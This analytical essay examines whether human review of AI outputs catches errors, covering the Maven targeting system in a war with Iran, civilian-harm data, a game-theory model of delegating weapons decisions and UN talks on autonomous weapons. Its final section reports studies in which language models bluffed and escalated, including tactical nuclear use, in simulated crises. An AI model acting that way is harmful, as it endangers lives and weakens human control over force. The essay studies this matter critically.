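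Fear of blame for a wrong override and loyalty to an employer also discourage dissent. After the Commission's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A reviewer in that position faces the consequences of an override immediately but may never learn that it was justified. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but Spatola describes similar pressure in public offices with productivity targets, where it becomes rational for staff to accept outputs routinely.

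The evidence that reviewers lose their skills is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings that trainees will accept a model's answers too early come from viewpoint and survey papers. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, which shows why a loss of skill would matter. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone whose skill declined.

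The usual remedy is to have the AI explain its output, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output, although this result was exploratory. But in a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. Another study in the same summary found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

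These findings are compatible if explanations mainly make people follow the AI more. That would raise their scores when the AI is better than they are and lower them when it is wrong. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that a district ranks low because rainfall was normal and prices were stable. Both facts may be correct, but an official would not learn from them that an armed group has closed the road. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a reason to make the effort.

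### When review helps

Review works best when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. The participants who identified birds were better at the task than the AI, and a field officer who has just driven the closed road knows things that a forecast based on rainfall leaves out. But her advantage is limited to what she has seen, so she will probably add errors if she also adjusts the forecasts for 50 districts she has never visited.

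Giving people and machines different parts of a task can also help. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments with some division of labour than in those with none. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not explain the better results. In most of the older decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and only three of the 106 assigned them separate parts in advance.

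Another option is to review only the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. The same reviewer checks only those 100. She corrects 12 errors and adds about two, so the total falls to about 40, compared with 58.5 when she reviews everything. She also has ten times as long for each case, which should improve her results. The remaining risk is that nobody will check the 20 errors the software did not mark as doubtful.

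Some skilled reviewers also do well with an accurate machine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases, and pathologists did harm by adopting its error in 12. That is 0.2 percent of all cases, but a tenth of those the AI got wrong. Diagnoses improved with the AI more often than they got worse. Because the trial compared pathologists using the AI with pathologists working alone, it supports giving them the AI but does not show that they improved on the AI's own diagnoses.

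Less experienced staff may gain the most from AI and also be the least able to review it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and showing the model's reasoning did not restore it. A hospital or an aid agency could reasonably give such a tool to its junior staff, but would be mistaken to treat them as the safeguard against its errors.

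Making a judgement before seeing the machine's may also help. The cadets had to identify each aircraft before they received any advice, and they seldom abandoned a correct answer afterwards. Every participant answered first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order mattered.

### Reasons for review that do not depend on accuracy

The arithmetic requires a known right answer, and many public decisions don't have one. Laux and Ruschemeier give hiring as an example. A company might test its software against a statistical measure of fairness, such as equal rates of selection for men and women. The overseer would have to apply European discrimination law, which depends more on context and on how judges see a case, and she would not have to accept the company's measure. Two competent overseers might disagree, and nobody could score either as right or wrong.

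Review can also protect people whose cases the reviewer never sees. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish oversight that corrects single outputs as they appear from oversight that looks for patterns and leads somebody to retrain or redesign the system. Suppose a reviewer notices that the software keeps treating sisters with similar names as one person, and that this causes 20 of its 50 errors. If the supplier fixes the fault, the next 1,000 decisions will contain 30 errors before review. That would soon make up for the 8.5 errors her reviews added. However, she could have found the same fault by examining a random sample, without the power to change each result.

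An organisation also needs people who can take over when the system fails or an attacker tampers with it. People affected by a decision may want a person to hear their case, and arguments from legitimacy support such a hearing even if it rarely changes the result.

All of these reasons support having staff who can hear appeals, study samples and switch the system off. They are weaker reasons for requiring a person to approve every output, even when the approval is more than a formality. The reviewer in the illustration can change any result, yet there would be 58.5 errors with her review, compared with 50 from the machine alone. An agency that requires such approval should measure d and f using test cases whose answers it already knows, and be able to explain what the people on its lists gain from the approval that makes up for the extra mistakes.

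## How speed and volume displace judgement in military targeting

Military software can propose targets faster than any staff can examine them, and reviewers may then approve most proposals without a proper check. The United States used software of this kind, the Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon keeps most of the details secret, so the public evidence comes from officials' statements, press reports and counts by outside monitors.

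### From detection to strike

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for applying AI to military intelligence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main products. Computer vision algorithms detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite footage, and the Maven Smart System combines this footage with radar data and text in a single display. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, compared the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field, now use it.

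A strike goes through several steps, and Maven contributes to most of those that come before a commander's approval.

| Step | Question to settle | Maven's part |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is anything here worth a closer look? | Supplies: algorithms mark objects in images |
| Identify and locate | What is it, whose is it, and where exactly? | Supplies: one map shows data from many sources |
| Prioritise | Which targets come first? | Ranks |
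| Prepare | What is the evidence for a strike? | Packages: the system turns the intelligence into a recommendation |
| Approve | Should we strike? | None, according to the Pentagon: a commander decides |
| Assess | What did we hit, and whom did we harm? | Depends on whether the military asks for it |

Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI systems combined hundreds of intelligence sources into targeting recommendations. She adds that Claude provided a layer of reasoning within Maven. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is in dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

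Of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, Maven automates much of the work of gathering and analysing information and part of the choice. The commander can still reject any target on the list, but unless the display shows how old the evidence is, she cannot tell whether a label was made this morning or ten years ago. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* reports a warning from Brianna Rosen, a former adviser at the US National Security Council, that machines now influence decisions before those decisions reach a human official.

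A strike in Syria in October 2019 is an early example. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

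A person ordered that attack, but he would have had no decision to make if the software had not found the vehicle. The software correctly detected the vehicle, but people had to work out, in the middle of a raid, who was inside it.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 by the one-month mark, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the same first-day figure from The Washington Post, which partly credited AI. The one-month figure is probably a little high. Brennan, citing US Central Command, gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Democracy Now! reported 11,000 on the 32nd day. Both counts work out at about 340 targets a day.

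On the first day, this meant one target every 86 seconds on average. This average does not measure the time available to review each target, because reviewers work in parallel and planners may have approved many targets weeks earlier. The number of reviewers and the time they spent on the targets are not public.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even if that person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days, they would have had only about five minutes per target. Palantir supplies the software, so Sankar has an interest in making the comparison striking. Lawyers and commanders may also have spent more time on each target afterwards.

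The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, made a similar claim under oath, telling a court on 15 June that Maven, using the Grok model from Elon Musk's xAI, had helped forces deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Software that produces targets cannot determine whether striking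 them will end the war, and leaders who count the targets struck can think they are making progress when they are not.

### How many targets ten reviewers can check

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers, each with 480 minutes a day, and software proposes 1,200 targets a day. The reviewers have 4,800 minutes between them, or 4 minutes per proposal. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can check 240 proposals, which is 20 percent. In general, if R reviewers have T minutes each, and N proposals need c minutes each, the share they can check is

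(R × T) / (N × c)

up to a maximum of 100 percent.

Software that finds targets faster increases the number of proposals to review each day without adding reviewers or lengthening their day. Suppose that 5 percent of proposals contain a serious error, and that reviewers can check 240 proposals a day, chosen at random, and catch every error in those they check. With 600 proposals a day, there would be 30 errors, and the reviewers would on average catch 12 and miss 18. With 1,200 proposals, there would be 60 errors, and they would still catch 12 but miss 48.

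The headquarters could assign 40 more reviewers, or strike only the 240 targets it has checked. It could shorten each check, for instance by having software place a recent satellite image beside each set of coordinates. It could also check targets near homes and schools first, but this works only if its data show where the schools are.

The easiest response is to spend 4 minutes on every proposal and count all 1,200 as reviewed. The headquarters could then truthfully say that a human had approved each strike. In 4 minutes, a reviewer might confirm that the coordinates match the file, but she would struggle to establish that the file is still correct. Her approval would be nominal for any target that needed a longer review.

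Some targets do need less than 20 minutes, such as a launcher that has just fired a missile, because the launch largely identifies it. A commander whose software prepares targets in a tenth of the time could also spend the hours saved on checking them instead of requesting more. But according to Wattan News Agency, Joseph Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, points out that armies adopt these systems to speed up decisions, while verifying the output requires them to slow down. Critics made a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September, which Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

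Mistakes can also have serious consequences before anyone fires. Wattan News Agency, citing CNN, reports that intelligence produced by AI led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the error only after they had moved forces to compel an inspection of the ship. One source said the episode nearly started a war.

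### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who put it at 168 or more, with more than 100 of the dead under 12. Democracy Now! reported more than 170 deaths.

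The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall has separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to O'Connor, media reports have blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. One possible explanation is that an old file listed the building as part of the base. The missile would then have hit the building it was aimed at, but the file's description of that building would have been at least ten years out of date.

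Nobody outside the investigation can say what part AI had in the mistake. Democracy Now! reported in March that the Pentagon was examining whether Maven had played a role, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. American forces used Maven in the opening bombardment, but the public does not know whether it proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list or merely displayed an entry that analysts had made years before. The public also does not know whether an algorithm examined recent images of the site, or how long any person spent on it. The reports of over-reliance on AI may be right, but officials have a motive to blame software rather than colleagues.

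Outdated data can cause deaths even when no AI is involved. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners used databases that did not show the embassy's new address. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what militaries already do.

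The school also shows why it matters whether a target can move. A missile launcher may drive away while a reviewer studies it, which may be a good reason to shorten the check. Speed is a poor reason to shorten the check on a building. The one in Minab had been outside the wall for about a decade, and planners could have checked it before the war began. At 20 minutes each, ten reviewers could check 1,000 fixed targets in a little over four days.

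### What happened after Maven reached Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether Maven makes targeting more or less careful in general. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson's book, Maven's algorithms arrived at an American base there in December 2017. In a study that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

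| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which is weaker evidence because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so the rise to more than one in five could be due to chance.

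The main difficulty is that the rules on strikes were loosened shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed an earlier standard under which commanders needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules could explain both the greater number of strikes and the higher toll per strike. They have mattered elsewhere too. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties to the rules on authorising strikes. Somalia may also have been an unusual place to test Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

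The study also cannot separate strikes that used AI from those that did not, because the Pentagon seldom discloses which did. Shabibi admits that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The figures are consistent with his more modest claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. But Maven may also have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused even more. AI could also have contributed to the toll without making any strike less accurate, by helping commanders find more targets.

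### The military case for speed

One of the best arguments officers have for faster targeting is the safety of their own crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations, credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A false alarm might make the crew turn unnecessarily, but a warning that arrives 20 minutes late is probably useless. An air force loses little by automating the relay, because the people who pass on such warnings add little judgement.

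Delay can also lead to deaths on the ground. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, a commander who waits for a complete file may be too late to stop it. In March, Cooper said that AI tools help American leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

Better information could also spare civilians. AI can compare data about a target from several sources much faster than an analyst can, and flag discrepancies. Targeting experts have suggested automatically checking each target against public sites such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. If a public map showed the school in Minab, such a check might have stopped the strike. People also make fatal mistakes on their own under pressure, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter jet.

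These arguments support faster warnings and better checks, neither of which requires a headquarters to give each reviewer more targets. An automatic comparison with public maps would shorten the check, so ten reviewers could properly examine more than 240 proposals a day. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. He also thinks that assessing the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Without such assessments, neither an army nor its critics can know whether its tools have made strikes more accurate.

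### Official assurances and the revised doctrine

American officials have repeatedly said that people remain in charge. Cooper confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using AI against Iran, but stressed that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране*. In June a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

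The official was responding to questions about the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the formal procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon had revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter describes a shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

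The doctrine also warns the military against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The revision also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said that the changes came from a multi-year review, so they may be unrelated to the war in Iran.

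The assurances and the doctrine are consistent, because the officials were describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future. In the future it describes, people would move from in the loop, where every strike needs their approval, to on the loop, where they monitor and a strike goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A proposal that nobody had time to check would then go ahead instead of waiting. At the headquarters with 1,200 proposals, reviewers who insisted on 20 minutes per check would leave 960 proposals a day unchecked, and those strikes would go ahead instead of being held back.

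The current assurance that a human is in the loop establishes very little, because it would hold even if a commander approved each target in a few seconds. To show that people exercise judgement, the Pentagon could publish how many targets each reviewer handles in a day, how long the checks take and how many proposals reviewers reject. It could withhold the locations and methods that would help an enemy.

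### Whether the autonomous weapons policy has changed

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last publicly revised in 2023. The directive requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level and requires much less than the meaningful human control that campaigners have sought at the Geneva talks on such weapons.

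In early June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that it ordered an update of the directive. NDTV gives the deadline as 90 days, which meant early September. As of early December there was no public confirmation that the Pentagon had issued a new version. It may have missed the deadline or approved a text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

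Drafters also faced a dispute about terms. In July, Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the existing definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to build up its autonomous forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and the officials setting it up want it operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

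A new directive could greatly affect those forces but change little about how the military uses Maven. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven does not meet this definition because it recommends targets to a person who approves them, even if that person has only seconds to decide. The 2023 version also sets no limit on how many targets a reviewer may be asked to approve in a day.

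## Why rival states find human control hard to agree on

A government may believe that human judgement leads to better decisions about the use of force and still give it up, because it fears that a rival will delegate to machines and act faster. Whether delegation makes sense for that government depends on how badly the machines' mistakes would harm it and on what it expects the rival to do.

### A game between two states

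The following game uses invented numbers for illustration. Two rival states each choose whether to keep proper human approval for attacks or to delegate the decision, so that AI output determines whether each attack goes ahead. The letter c stands for what a state loses through its own unreviewed errors, such as attacks on its own troops or a war that nobody intended. The table shows one state's results, where higher is better, and the rival faces the same numbers.

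| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human approval | 3 | 0 |
| State delegates | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If c is 0.5, a state that delegates gets 3.5 instead of 3 when its rival keeps human approval, and 1.5 instead of 0 when its rival delegates. Each state therefore delegates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each ends up with 1.5 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever c is below 1.

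If c is between 1 and 2, the better choice depends on the rival. At c = 1.5, delegating against a rival that keeps human approval brings only 2.5, so the state does better to keep it too. But if the rival delegates, keeping approval brings 0 and delegating brings 0.5. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps human approval. Keeping it is then worth 3p on average, and delegating is worth

p(4 − c) + (1 − p)(2 − c) = 2p + 2 − c

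The state should keep human control if p, its confidence that its rival will do the same, is greater than 2 − c. At c = 1.5 it needs to be more than 50 percent confident, and at c = 1.1 more than 90 percent. When c is above 2, the state does better by keeping control whatever its rival does.

Inspections can therefore be enough when c is between 1 and 2, because they give each state grounds to trust the other. When c is below 1, an agreement would also need a penalty, since a state that learns its rival has kept human approval can still gain by delegating. If a state that delegates has a probability q of being caught by inspectors, and then loses F, the effect is the same as adding q × F to c. With c at 0.5 and a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of violations for mutual trust to sustain human control, and more than three quarters for keeping control to be the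 better choice whatever the rival did.

Rival states would find it difficult to agree on human control of weapons because it is hard to inspect. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect a software update that lets a drone attack without the operator's approval it needed the day before. An inspector might confirm that somebody approved an attack without learning whether that person had time to judge it. Logs of how long each review took would help, but few armies would show their targeting records to an enemy, and an army could falsify them.

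The game leaves out the fact that states meet repeatedly. If each noticed at once when the other delegated, the threat of retaliation could sustain human control even at c = 0.5, because a state that delegated first would gain 0.5 once and then lose 1.5 in every later round. The game also assumes that leaders know c and that the side with faster attacks gains a large advantage, though the war with Iran gives some reason to doubt that advantage. It also leaves out partial delegation, such as letting a machine shoot down missiles but not attack people.

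Perhaps the most important omission is harm to others. Civilians killed abroad count towards c only if the government suffers for their deaths, so an army that never investigates its mistakes may have a low c and a strong reason to delegate. Investigations, compensation and prosecutions would raise c, even if the rival did nothing similar.

### What the expert group agreed

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how states respond to this problem. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, according to bdnews24 (2026). In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

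The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a summary of the report's elements that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave at a preparatory meeting the following week. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons, confirm that international humanitarian law applies to them and set out related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgement to ensure that armies comply with the law, and include measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

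The definition depends on what a weapon can do. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A United Nations transcript records in den Bosch explaining on the last day of the talks that the designers' purpose makes no difference, so a manufacturer could not exclude a drone from the definition by saying it was built for supervised use. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. The definition covers a drone told to attack any tank it finds, but apparently not one told to attack a particular formation of tanks that soldiers have picked out themselves.

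States reached consensus on the report by leaving out detail. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that diplomats were still arguing over the section on human judgement and control. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the draft's specific measures for exercising such control. After states adopted the report, Panama complained that it lacked some practical guidance on exercising control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs.

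Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a state can endorse the elements without changing what it does. The elements contain no inspections or penalties, so they do not change the payoffs in the game.

Non-binding principles may still be useful. Inspectors cannot check for autonomous weapons until governments agree on what counts as one, and the American delegation said the group had long lacked a shared definition. A state that has accepted the need for human judgement will also find it harder to argue later that a machine may decide alone, even if no court can enforce that commitment.

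### The case against a treaty and the case for one

The United States argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the department was not convinced the law is insufficient, and said these weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. At the preparatory meeting, American diplomats asked for more time to clarify how existing rules apply and proposed that states voluntarily share how they implement them.

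Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Its delegate said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide on its own forms and methods of control. India stressed that states face different security conditions.

These governments have good reason to be wary of a treaty that nobody can verify. A state that complied while its rival cheated would face the worst possible outcome. A ban could also lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. But neither Washington nor Moscow has published evidence establishing that they do, and if each state defined human control for itself, its rivals would have little reason to trust it.

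The ICRC objects in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, doubts that machines can read the signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

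The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may carry only civilians. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The proposal meets part of the American argument, because it would allow autonomous weapons where machines are most likely to be accurate. The ICRC found both restrictions missing from the July draft, and the September elements contain neither in the form it proposed.

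Existing law also has no rule on how much time or information a person needs to judge an attack. Austria warned that without common rules each state will develop its own interpretation. The United States replies that states can settle such questions by clarifying existing law. That might work if they published the results, but an army that keeps its reviews secret can claim to follow almost any interpretation.

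### The result in November

The parties met again from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, Khaama Press reported. The conference's chair suggested a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

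Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates bargained informally. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites press reports that delegates announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, a weaker word than "negotiate". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which had wanted more, gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

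Under the deal, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one.

The convention's consensus rule lets any party block a decision. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Consensus is far more demanding. If each of the 128 parties independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, the chance of no objections would be about 28 percent (0.99 to the power of 128).

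Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. But the rule also gives the major military powers a reason to take part, and South Korea argued that the talks need all of them to be effective. The alternative is a treaty without them, such as the Ottawa Convention of 1997 on landmines, which countries frustrated with the consensus rule negotiated elsewhere. The United States never ratified that treaty, but WGCU notes that over time the country stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles.

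The landmine treaty also shows the limits of this approach. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland had accepted the ban for years, but in 2025 they decided to leave, citing the increased threat from Russia, which had never joined. States in the middle range of the game would likewise leave an agreement if they judged that the threat from a rival outside it had grown.

It is hard to judge how well the game explains the November result. The behaviour of American and Russian diplomats fits a value of c below 1, but it also fits a higher value if neither side trusted the other. European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, and several of these countries develop such weapons. Many of the treaty's supporters have none, so they would give up little under a ban. But Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report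 by The Guardian, lists China and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although both make military drones on a large scale. China may have expected others to block the text. The American position may also partly reflect a wider distrust of international law, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords" on the weekend before the conference opened.

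### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rival states have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The game suggests that this was easier because a mistaken launch could lead to the destruction of the country that made it. That makes c very high, so each state has reason to keep human control even if its rival does not. The pledge therefore needed no inspectors, but it probably changed little for the same reason.

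A promise that a human will make the decision to launch is also narrow. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. He was deciding what to tell his superiors, who had no part in that judgement. A government could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep this promise. The United States, Britain and France had made a wider pledge in 2022, which covers actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

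Fear of a surprise attack can weaken the case for human control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to act before any missile was launched. But the designers automated much of the process because they thought delay might make retaliation impossible.

Later diplomacy has not extended the 2024 statement much. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Governments also reject texts that might restrict their warning systems or expose how these work, so voting against the resolution does not mean that either country plans to automate a launch. According to Antena 3, American officials said that Trump and Xi had discussed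 human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. Washington was still reluctant to accept a treaty.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how AI systems might make such decisions by having language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries and chose among actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences.

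All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that companies use to make a model safe and helpful. A government would be unlikely to use that version, but milder escalation also appeared in models that had received such training.

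Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, so it could bluff. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever withdrew or gave in to its opponent. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply under a deadline.

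The result about deadlines is worrying because speed is a main reason to delegate decisions to AI. But the 95 percent figure represents only 20 of 21 games, and no lives were at stake in them. The models may have imitated the strategic theory and fiction in their training data. Payne's design also supplied the crisis, the deadline and many possible steps of escalation. Neither experiment had people play the same games, so neither can show that human leaders would have done better.

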